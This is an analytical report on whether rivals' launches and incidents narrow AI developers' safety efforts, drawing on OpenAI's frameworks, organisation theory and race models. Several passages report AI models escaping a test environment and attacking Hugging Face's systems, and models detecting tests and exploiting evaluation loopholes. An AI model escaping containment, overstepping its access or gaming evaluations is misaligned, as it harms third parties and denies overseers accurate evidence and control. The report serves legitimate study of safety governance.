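# How competitive pressure and incidents affect the safety decisions of AI developers

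## What does it mean for a developer's safety objectives to narrow?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also test those models for danger and decide whether to release them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes most efforts to manage AI risks as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements. How well the risks are managed therefore depends a good deal on what a company's safety staff aim to do, and on whether they keep pursuing those aims when it becomes difficult.

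One such circumstance is competitive pressure, meaning the loss of customers, funding, staff or influence that a company expects if a rival releases first or releases something better. Another is an incident, meaning an unplanned event in which a model, or the way people handled it, caused harm or broke a limit the developer had set. Either might make a safety effort more serious, but the worry is that it might also make the effort narrower, so that the company tries to prevent fewer kinds of harm, checks less carefully, accepts more risk or stops looking far ahead.

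### Who tests, and who decides

The term "safety team" covers several jobs. At the end of 2023, OpenAI divided them among three groups, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). Safety Systems looked after existing products such as ChatGPT, Superalignment worked on superintelligent models that nobody had yet built, and Preparedness assessed the newest models for catastrophic risks. These jobs remain, although OpenAI has since changed how it divides them.

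Much of the work consists of evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two types. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests run on every model the policy covers, each with a preset score that signals possible danger. "Deep dives" are slow and expensive, and include laboratory studies, consultations with experts and assessments by outside organisations. The tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions on topics such as how to fix a laboratory process that has gone wrong. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it, and OpenAI treats even that result as a lower bound.

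*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) defines red-teaming as deliberately provoking failures in a model with hostile prompts and other attacks. It can be a large undertaking. OpenAI reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested successive snapshots of GPT-4o for several months before its launch in 2024.

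Safeguards are measures that keep a model's dangerous abilities from causing harm, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring for misuse and banning the people responsible, restricting access to trusted customers, and cutting the model off from the internet. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must have safeguards in place or halt. OpenAI has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it would significantly expand an existing route to severe harm, and it must have safeguards before release. A model is "Critical" if it would open a new route with no ready precedent, and it must have safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A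 threshold can affect a developer's decisions before the developer is certain that a model has reached it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

A safety framework is a published corporate policy that sets out how a company manages catastrophic risk and why its practices keep that risk acceptable. This definition comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which studied twelve frameworks. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a particular model. For major releases, OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of testing, the results in each risk category and the reasoning behind the release,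 though it may redact or summarise them.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from across the company reviews the test results and makes recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's involvement. A committee of the board of directors can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The advisory group has no veto, and the person who decides also has a business to run, so commercial pressure can affect the decision without changing any test results.

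That arrangement dates from April 2025 and may not last. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, with determinations that "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Under the 2025 text, the group reviewed every release within the policy's scope. The word "may" could reflect loose drafting or a smaller role for the group, and the sentence alone doesn't show which. Outsiders often know less about other developers. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks leave unclear who has the final say on steps as large as pausing development.

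### Scope, depth, standard, horizon

Narrowing, then, is a reduction in what a safety effort tries to achieve, and it can happen along four dimensions.

Scope is the set of harms the safety effort covers. Depth is how much testing each harm gets. A developer that replaces a month of expert red-teaming with an automated test suite reduces depth, unless the suite catches as much. OpenAI's 2025 framework links automated tests to a faster pace of releases and keeps periodic deep dives to check them. Standard is how safe a model must be to count as safe enough. It falls when a developer lowers a pass mark or ties it to what rivals do. One clause of OpenAI's framework permits tying it to rivals under certain conditions. Horizon is how far ahead the developer plans. In April 2025, OpenAI had not specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, and it committed to halting development at that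 level until it had. Stelling and colleagues observe that companies tend to promise to develop protective measures instead of naming them in advance.

Plenty of changes look like narrowing and are something else. The change log in OpenAI's 2025 framework happens to contain a specimen of each.

Sensible prioritisation moves effort to where it does more good while the aim stays put. OpenAI "deprioritized" safety drills that year because it was shifting its attention to continuous red-teaming, which it considered more durable. If red-teaming finds what the drills would have found, nothing has narrowed. (It is not obvious that it does. A drill ordinarily rehearses how staff respond in an emergency, and attacking a model does not practise that.)

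Abandoning a commitment can raise the safety standard if the old rule was badly designed. OpenAI used to check its safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model. It now calls that approach flawed and assesses each safeguard separately instead. The flaw is probably that a model can score low just by refusing the test questions, and a low score is then little evidence of what happens when an attacker gets around the refusal.

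Sometimes only the wording changes. OpenAI removed the risk levels "low" and "medium", saying they played no part in its actual work. But under the original 2023 rule, as MediaNama reported it, the company could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. Under the 2025 rule, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The new standard may be equivalent, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

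Two questions help to separate these cases from actual narrowing. The first is whether someone is still responsible for the aim and has the power to delay a release over it, which an organisation chart can sometimes show. The second is whether the company's reason would have held if no rival had launched and nothing had gone wrong. So many of the cases remain in dispute because nobody can observe what would have happened in those circumstances.

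One such dispute is about persuasion, which OpenAI tracked as a catastrophic risk in 2023 and removed from its framework in 2025. OpenAI said that the framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that persuasion does not fit. It said it would instead address persuasion through rules against political manipulation and investigations of influence campaigns. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that the top level of the old persuasion scale described an ability that society would have no way to cope with, and that such frameworks exist to track risks long before they become problems. This objection is strong against any argument based on how persuasive models are today, but weaker against the claim that other staff are handling the risk.

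OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, brought the category back as "harmful manipulation". It also sets a far lower threshold for severe harm, which includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. But its treatment of manipulation has little depth so far. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. Counting the risk categories in only one of the two documents would misstate the scope of OpenAI's safety objectives.

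### Sixty person-weeks

In a hypothetical example, a safety team of ten people has six weeks before a release, and it divides those 60 person-weeks among six objectives, ten for each. Five objectives are to test whether the model helps with biological weapons, helps with cyberattacks, stays inside its test environment (containment), and manipulates people, and how it treats users in distress. The sixth is to design tests for next year's model.

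In one scenario, a rival launches a strong product and management brings the release forward by a month. That leaves the team two weeks, or 20 person-weeks, so it keeps only its work on biology and cyberattacks. In another scenario, no rival appears, but the model escapes its test environment and damages another company's servers. Management then assigns all 60 person-weeks to containment.

| | Ordinary plan | After the rival's launch | After the incident |
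|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Six objectives | Two | One |
| Depth | 10 person-weeks each, over six weeks | Still 10 each, over two weeks | 60 on containment, none elsewhere |
| Standard | Pass marks agreed beforehand | The same on paper | Higher for containment |
| Horizon | Includes next year's tests | This release | The fault just found |

The depth row doesn't show that depth can fall after the rival's launch even though the two remaining objectives get exactly as many hours as before. This can happen because some work can't be done in less time. If outside red-teamers need three weeks to learn their way around a model, they can't be included in a two-week schedule, however many people the company assigns.

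Outsiders don't see how the team spends its person-weeks. After the rival's launch, they see an early release date and a system card with two chapters where the previous card had five. The tests for next year's model never appeared in a card, so outsiders can't see any effect of dropping them until next year. The company could fill the three gaps with results from the previous model, which might be reasonable if the new model is a slight update. After the incident, outsiders see a delay, a candid public account of what went wrong and a long new chapter on containment. The company looks as if it is taking safety more seriously, and for containment it is. Whether the team has narrowed its aims permanently depends on what management does when the six weeks are up. If management holds the release until the team has worked on the other five objectives, the incident will have done little more than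 delay the release.

A reaction that organisation theorists call threat rigidity would produce both outcomes. The hypothesis is that organisations under threat use less information, centralise control and fall back on familiar responses. The incident version also has a real parallel in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, spoke of having to "focus our energy" on bringing training runs up to the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Her remark shows OpenAI concentrating on one objective, but not whether any other objective lost people to it.

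### What outsiders can look for

Since the objectives themselves are internal, outsiders work from signs, and each sign has an innocent reading.

- Testing time. Fewer days between a finished model and its release suggest less depth, but better automation would shorten the interval too. A steady interval is no proof of steady depth either. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a week of testing may buy less than it once did.
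- A system card that comes out weeks after the model, or never. Perhaps the team had not finished the tests; perhaps it had, and only the writing was late. Some releases also fall outside the policy, since OpenAI's framework covers only those with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address.
- Risk categories that disappear from a framework, as persuasion did. The check here is whether they turn up in another document or with another team, and with what resources.
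- Standards that refer to competitors. Stelling and colleagues found several developers measuring risk this way and warn that it could let the whole industry weaken its standards together. The defence is that withholding an ability protects few people once anyone can get it from somebody else.
- Safety staff who move to other teams, or whose team ceases to exist.

The last of these is the easiest to misread, as a dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team shows. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that neither side disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI adds that its research leaders in these areas all report to its head of safety. Nobody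 appears to have lost a job. Constantin objects that no single team has a view of all the risks any more. One could answer that specialists do better work close to the people who build the models. Neither argument establishes a change in scope, depth, standard or horizon. Finding one would require comparing the team's list of objectives from June with the list from September.

Nobody outside the companies has such lists, and researchers have rarely looked for them. *Whose Safety? (2026)*, a survey of 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025, found that about 1% study people and 0.4% audit a system. Its sample comes almost entirely from machine-learning and language-processing venues, so it could miss work by organisation researchers, but the proportions are still tiny. A 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues studied the wider AI safety community, including its forums, forecasting platforms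 and prize competitions, rather than companies' safety teams, according to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026).

The closest evidence to direct observation comes from Ren and colleagues, who interviewed 17 people in China involved in red-teaming or closely related work. They describe organisational resistance and inertia, red-teamers with little standing, and risks to vulnerable users that went unseen until after release. They also cite earlier research by Ali and colleagues, which found that responsible AI staff struggled to put ethics first under the pressure of product launches and lost institutional memory whenever management reorganised their teams. These findings are consistent with the idea that launches constrain safety work, but they don't measure the effect. Only six of the participants whose workplaces the study describes worked inside technology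 companies, more than half had under a year's experience of red-teaming, and a single interview with each person cannot show whether a team's objectives changed after a rival's launch. No published study appears to have followed a safety team's objectives through either a launch or an incident.

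## Why would pressure narrow what an organisation attends to?

We have no direct records of what AI safety teams set out to do, so the reasons to expect narrowing come mostly from research on other kinds of organisation. That research offers several conflicting explanations. People who feel threatened may stop noticing things or take more risks, while people who feel safe may get used to a danger. An organisation may also have strict written rules that its staff don't follow.

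### Threat rigidity

The management scholars Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed the threat-rigidity hypothesis in 1981. *Changes in the work environment for creativity* (Amabile and Conti, 1999) applies the hypothesis to a company that was cutting staff and gives the hypothesis's definition of a threat: an outside event or circumstance that leads people to expect harm to their vital interests. At an AI developer, a rival's launch meets this definition if staff think it endangers the company's funding, and an incident does if they expect customers to leave or governments to intervene.

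According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the 1981 paper, people in a threatened organisation process less information, because they attend to fewer things and use fewer channels to learn about them. Control also tightens, as influence passes to fewer people higher up the hierarchy. Together these effects push the organisation towards its dominant response, which is whatever it has learned to do best.

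Suppose a rival's launch alarms an AI company. Threat rigidity theory predicts that managers will ask for daily figures comparing the two models, while a memo about users in distress goes unread. The chief executive will take over a release decision that a committee used to make, and the company will fall back on habit. A company used to shipping quickly will ship, but one that has spent years holding back releases until the last test result came in will hold this one back too. The theory points towards less safety at AI developers only because they have had far more practice at launching models than at withholding them.

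Staw and his co-authors did not think rigidity was always a mistake. A response that worked before will probably work again when circumstances change gradually, but when they change radically, earlier lessons no longer apply and repeating the old response makes the danger worse. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis* (Plotnick and Turoff, 2014) reviewed the later literature and reached much the same view. An AI developer faces both kinds of threat. If users find a new wording that gets round a model's refusals, the staff who fixed the last such problem can probably fix this one the same way. But if a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test, running the usual tests faster is the wrong response.

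Staw and his co-authors predicted rigidity when a group blames the threat on something outside it and expects to win. Members then rally round their leaders and ignore or play down dissenting views. People who cite the theory often leave out its opposite prediction for a group that blames its own failings or expects to lose. In that case, cohesion falls, leaders lose authority, people dissent and control loosens.

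The theory predicts rigidity in a race between AI companies that all think they can win. It may not predict rigidity after an incident. OpenAI's models escaped from OpenAI's own test environment before they attacked Hugging Face, so staff had reason to blame the company, and the theory would then predict more argument inside it. The hypothetical safety team that put all 60 person-weeks into containment would show threat rigidity only if the people in charge saw the danger as coming from outside, such as from regulators or the press, and thought they could overcome it.

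The evidence for the theory is thinner than its fame suggests. Staw and his co-authors collected no new data but drew on earlier studies, and those on individuals were largely from the 1940s and 1950s. They also admitted that the studies used overlapping but not equivalent notions of threat and control. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research since then for the *Journal of Management*. They keep the central idea that people and organisations under threat revert to familiar responses, even when this is not ideal. But they find that researchers have strayed from the theory's assumptions and core arguments and have done little to develop it. They call for research on which kinds of threat produce rigidity, what contexts strengthen or prevent it, and how its effects develop over time and across individuals, groups and organisations. The kind of threat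 matters a great deal for AI developers, who may face threats as different as a rival's launch and an escaped model.

In a newer study with a stronger design, *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism*, Asija and Ringov used a quasi-natural experiment, comparing firms that circumstances had exposed to a threat to different degrees. They found that the threat of losing knowledge could make firms' research and development less dynamic. AI developers depend on research and development, so this setting is closer to theirs than most, but losing knowledge is a different threat from a rival having a better product.

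Evidence on how information flows under pressure is mixed. As the energy company Enron collapsed, a few employees came to send most of its emails and people relied more on colleagues they trusted, which looks like rigidity. But at an information-services firm that faced tougher competition, leaders' networks grew, as did staff networks at an education agency after budget cuts. *The Effects of Competition and Scarcity on Interpersonal Communication in Organizations* describes these studies and notes that layoffs, mergers or pay schemes might explain any of the changes.

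The same work reports an experiment designed to separate the causes. 718 people in 123 groups played a sales game and could share their results with each other. In half the groups, players could also earn a tiny bonus for outperforming their peers, worth less than they stood to gain by sharing freely. In the first phase, players without the bonus shared their results about 61 times on average, and players with it about 51 times. The networks in the groups with the bonus were also sparser and more centralised, as threat rigidity would predict.

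Yet the players don't seem to have felt threatened. They reported few negative emotions. Those with the bonus took longer over their choices. Among players who mentioned sharing when describing a good strategy, the odds of recommending limits on it were 4.7 times as high with the bonus as without. Players with the bonus were apparently hiding information on purpose. A fall in customer demand, which might seem more threatening, made no difference to sharing.

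The bonus made colleagues compete with one another, whereas AI developers compete with other companies. The result is therefore most relevant to a developer that responds to outside competition by making its own employees compete, for instance by ranking its teams.

### Losing resources and losing control

Other researchers expect a threatened organisation to take more risks. They start from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. The theory holds that people compare outcomes with a reference point, often what they already have. They prefer a sure gain to a gamble when they are above that point, but prefer a gamble that might wipe out the loss when they are below it.

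Suppose a developer will certainly lose 100 large customers if it delays a launch for more testing. If it launches now, it has an even chance of losing none or losing 200 because of an accident. The expected loss is 100 customers either way (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 200 = 100), but prospect theory predicts that managers will launch. If they were instead choosing between a sure gain of 100 customers and an even chance of gaining 200 or none, it predicts they would take the sure gain. The theory therefore implies that a company that is falling behind will take more risks than one that is ahead.

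In *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006) try to reconcile this with threat rigidity by asking what the organisation stands to lose. When managers expect to lose resources such as money, they search more widely and try things that others in their field would not. One of their examples is the University of Wisconsin System, which departed from its usual budgeting practices as the state's contribution shrank. When managers expect to lose control over events, they fall back on what the field already accepts. Here they cite activist organisations that adopted the structures their constituents expected, but only far enough to satisfy them.

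On this account, an AI developer that loses customers and funding to a rival has lost resources, so it might break with accepted practice and release a model without the customary tests. If a model escapes its test environment, the developer has lost control and would turn to accepted safeguards. This would explain why races might loosen safety and incidents tighten it. But George and colleagues illustrate their propositions with examples and don't test them. They also report that managers' perceptions of threats to resources and threats to control correlate moderately (between 0.50 and 0.56), so a manager may well see both in the same event. At extreme levels of loss and uncertainty, they note, prospect theory's predictions come to resemble those of threat rigidity. Accepted practice also isn't necessarily safe, because a company that copies its peers will test lightly if they all do.

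In a 2005 study of newspapers that faced competition from the internet, Clark Gilbert found that a sense of threat led them to put money into online ventures but also to hold on more tightly to their old routines. An AI developer that followed the same pattern would hire more safety staff after an incident and have them run the same tests as before. Its safety budget would be poor evidence of whether its aims had widened.

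The long debate between threat rigidity and the behavioural theory of the firm, which predicts that organisations in trouble will search for new solutions, persists partly because of what researchers count. In *The Problem of Unobservables in Organizational Learning Theories*, De Schryver argues that most studies look at rare risk-taking during hard times and pay too little attention to the conservative things people do every day. Accounts of AI developers could easily have the same bias, since the news covers rushed releases but not routine repeats of standard tests.

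### Getting used to danger

Unlike threat rigidity and prospect theory, which both begin with people who fear a loss, normalisation of deviance can happen to people who aren't afraid.

On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, urged NASA administrators not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the boosters' rubber O-ring seals could fail. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven astronauts died.

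For years before the Challenger disaster, engineers had recorded O-ring erosion on shuttle flights. Those flights returned safely, and each safe return made the erosion easier to accept. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the disaster, called this process the "normalization of deviance". She found that the people who approved the launch were experienced and sincerely believed it was safe. She rejected the "amoral calculator" explanation, in which managers know that a launch breaks safety norms and decide that the benefits are worth it.

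*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) takes four mechanisms from the literature on organisational failures. The first is production pressure, which makes safety work look like an obstacle, until the people who urge caution have to prove that something is dangerous. At NASA, after the launch schedule had slipped several times, the engineers who wanted to wait had to show that the launch was unsafe, whereas NASA had previously needed to show that a launch was safe. The second is false assurance from past success, which leads people to take the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. The third is structural secrecy, in which safety information is lost through division of labour and layers of reporting, without anyone trying to hide it. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight as regulators and the companies they regulate become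 collaborators.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. Barkett and colleagues trace the software to competition. When Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing chose to modify the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. That was faster and cheaper, and airlines would avoid costly simulator training if regulators accepted the plane as a variant of the old one. Larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added MCAS to compensate. Boeing first intended MCAS to act only in rare situations, but then expanded its authority and made it rely on a single sensor. Somebody assessed the result as acceptable at each change.

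Past success also contributed. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, write that Boeing pointed regulators to the system's good performance on the KC-46 military tanker, although the 737 MAX version differed in key ways that nobody explained to pilots. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had left much of the certification work to Boeing employees who acted as its representatives. Some FAA engineers objected to how the certification was going, but according to a Congressional inquiry, their managers overruled them.

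Barkett and colleagues illustrate structural secrecy with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators habitually handled small faults without reporting or analysing them. When a valve stuck open, information that would have helped existed in the system but did not reach the people who could act on it.

Normalisation mainly affects the standard, one of the four dimensions of narrowing. Engineers at NASA and its contractors went on recording O-ring erosion, so the hazard stayed in scope, but people became willing to accept more erosion.

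### From NASA to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms now operate at once in AI companies, none of which is much more than a decade old. Commercial and national rivalry creates production pressure. When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, it becomes harder to demand stricter tests for the next, more capable model. Safety researchers, product teams and executives work in separate parts of a company, so a worrying result can fail to reach the person who decides on a release. Developers also write, run and enforce the tests that are supposed to restrain them, much as Boeing employees certified Boeing's aircraft. On this view, a company could complete every safety process it has and still drift towards a disaster.

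This is plausible as a warning, but there is only weak evidence that it describes AI developers. Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so every case is a failure. They acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms operate, not how often they end badly. Learning how much production pressure contributes would require studying organisations that faced the same pressure and avoided disaster. Airbus was competing with Boeing, for instance, and comparing how the two companies certified their aircraft would reveal more than the Boeing case alone. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found the mechanisms in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, but this result was to be expected because the review covered research that applies the concept of normalisation.

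They also measured nothing inside a laboratory. For their claim that the burden of proof has shifted at AI developers as it did at NASA, they cite four works, three of which came out between 2014 and 2018: a mathematical model of an AI race, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a conference paper on the rhetoric of races. Those three cannot document how today's developers decide on releases. OpenAI's 2025 framework formally puts the burden on those who want to release, since a model rated High must have adequate safeguards first. Outsiders can't see whether the burden falls the same way in OpenAI's meetings.

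Barkett and colleagues' evidence for structural secrecy comes partly from safety researchers who resigned and said publicly that their companies put products before safety. Their testimony deserves weight because they saw decisions that outsiders did not, but they also disagreed strongly enough to leave. The testimony may also describe a different problem. If managers heard a warning and rejected it, the information reached them, so structural secrecy was not the cause.

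Of the four mechanisms, erosion of oversight fits AI development worst. Barkett and colleagues call it perhaps the most advanced of the four, though they also describe AI governance as embryonic, and oversight has to exist before it can erode. A lack of oversight may be just as dangerous as its erosion, but it is not evidence of drift.

They cite the attack on Hugging Face as a sign that their concern is no longer hypothetical. But departures become normalised when they do no visible harm, and this one compromised another company's systems. A series of smaller, earlier escapes that staff had noticed and come to regard as routine would be better evidence.

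Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof", and that resignations and rewritten policies could equally come from organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. They propose distinguishing learning from normalising deviance by looking at when and how a developer changes its safety framework. Changes that come from learning should follow new information about safety and qualify or strengthen capability thresholds, while changes that come from normalising deviance should follow competitive events and make the procedures more permissive.

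Researchers can apply this test to published frameworks, but they need to compare the texts themselves because developers do not always announce changes. Timing alone will often not show why a framework changed. For example, OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face and while Astra was awaiting release. If the new text turned out to be more permissive in some respect, either the attack or the pending release could be the reason.

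### Rules on display

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan used the term "decoupling" to describe how organisations handle rules that don't suit their work. An organisation adopts some rules and structures because outsiders regard them as proper. If staff applied those rules strictly, the rules would get in the way of the work or contradict one another. The organisation therefore keeps the rules visibly in place but lets staff sort out the work informally.

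George and colleagues suggest that managers under pressure who can't tell whether an event threatens their resources or their control may respond to both possibilities at once, taking a risky action and a conventional one and keeping the two separate. For example, an AI developer might respond to a rival's launch by cutting its testing time and publishing a longer safety framework in the same month.

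Decoupling can happen without anyone being cynical. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations in which people perform risk management as an end in itself, and it loses its connection with reducing risk. They suspect that people now audit and document AI models as a ritual of this kind, without considering how it leads to safe outcomes. A long system card could then be accurate and still make nobody safer. Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organisation theorist, suggested that talk can compensate for action. An organisation that speaks firmly in favour of a goal may find it easier to act against that goal, because the talk has already satisfied the people who care. If he is right, a strict framework might occasionally make lax practice easier.

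A gap between rules and practice can also be harmless. General rules fit particular cases badly, and staff who depart from a rule may be more careful than it requires. For example, they may hold back a model that the framework allows them to release.

Decoupling and normalisation lead to opposite expectations about whether published frameworks will change. People who have come to see a departure from a rule as normal will eventually rewrite the rule to match. An organisation that decouples its practice from its rules has no need to rewrite them, because the strict version keeps outsiders content. A weaker framework may therefore mean that a company has become more honest about what it was already doing, and an unchanged framework does not show that practice has stayed the same.

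Barkett and colleagues derived the table's prediction about documents under normalisation. Most of the other entries apply older theories to AI developers, whom the original theorists did not have in mind.

| Theory | After a rival's launch | After an incident | In published documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat rigidity | Fewer people decide, staff attend to fewer risks, and the company does what it has practised most | The same if staff blame outsiders and expect to recover; more dissent and looser control if they blame the company | Fewer risk categories, and more decisions reserved for executives |
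| Prospect theory | A company that is behind gambles on an early release; one that is ahead is more cautious | A gamble to win back lost customers, unless managers mainly fear losing control and turn to accepted safeguards | New exceptions for a company that has fallen behind |
| Normalisation of deviance | A little less caution each time a quick release goes well | Staff come to treat minor incidents as routine; a serious one may interrupt the drift | More permissive wording, with changes that follow competitive events |
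| Decoupling | Less testing under an unchanged policy | New policies and committees, with little change in how staff test and release models | Strict wording, whatever staff do |

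## Do people choose less safety when they are in a race?

Organisation theory offers reasons why pressure might narrow a safety effort, but little idea of how much safety anyone would give up. Game theorists have tried to work that out by calculating how much safety each developer in a race would choose, given what its rivals choose. They mostly leave aside fear and habit and assume that developers choose rationally. Two researchers have also run an experiment in which people played such a race for money.

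### Safety as a handicap

Much of the later work refers to the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

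A less capable team can therefore win by being careless. For example, a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.1. A team with a capability of 0.5 can beat it by choosing a safety level of 0.3, which gives a score of 0.2. Its win raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%.

How much safety a team will give up depends on how much it loses if another team wins, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, e. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company could have a high e without any ill feeling toward its rivals, for example because it would lose its customers and investors to the winner.

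### How much safety the leader can afford

Now suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second-ranked team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second-ranked team must choose a level just below s − Δ to overtake it, because it has to make up for its lower capability by taking fewer precautions.

If the follower overtakes, its AI succeeds with a probability of about s − Δ, and since success is worth 1 and disaster 0, that is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s and the follower gets s(1 − e) on average. Overtaking pays only when

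s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

So Δ/e is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to cut its own precautions and win. Safety can't exceed 1, so the leader's level is Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but justify it briefly in words instead of algebra.

With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff if it stays behind | Follower's payoff if it just overtakes |
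|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last two columns match in every row, which confirms that the follower has no reason to overtake. In the top row, the follower regards defeat as being as bad as disaster, so it has nothing to lose, and the leader can keep only as much safety as its lead allows. Doubling the lead would help as much as halving the enmity.

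The most capable team still wins in all of these cases. The danger comes from the precautions that the leader gives up to stay ahead. A close rival is therefore enough for competition to affect a company's safety, even if the company is winning and isn't reckless by temperament.

### More information, more teams

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

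| What teams know about capability | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the second-ranked team is close, which happens more often than all the teams being weak.

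In this model, disaster is usually more likely when there are more teams and when teams know each other's capabilities, but both patterns have exceptions. If enmity between teams is low and cutting precautions helps a team get much further ahead, the race can be safer when teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. If capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger because a weak team is less likely to win.

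The result about information may also depend on the assumption that each team sets its safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop, and both face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced technology gets ahead of a slowly rising safety threshold. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews work by Fudenberg and Koh on this kind of game, in which companies find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. A company that is willing to slow down if its rival does needs to see whether the rival has slowed down.

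### Dividing the same resources among more companies

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that companies racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks, each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a company's chance of getting there first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the company down. The companies see enormous value in being first, according to *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago account of the work for general readers.

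When more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger proportion into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. As an invented example, a single company with 100 researchers might assign 50 of them to safety, while four companies with 25 researchers might each assign five, for a total of 20.

In the real AI industry, though, a new competitor usually brings its own money rather than taking a share of a fixed pool, so total resources change along with the number of companies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat the effect of resources separately and find that it depends on the number of companies. Giving every company more resources always speeds up AGI. It also makes AGI safer when the number of companies is below a critical level, because they can spend more on both speed and safety. Above that level, the extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

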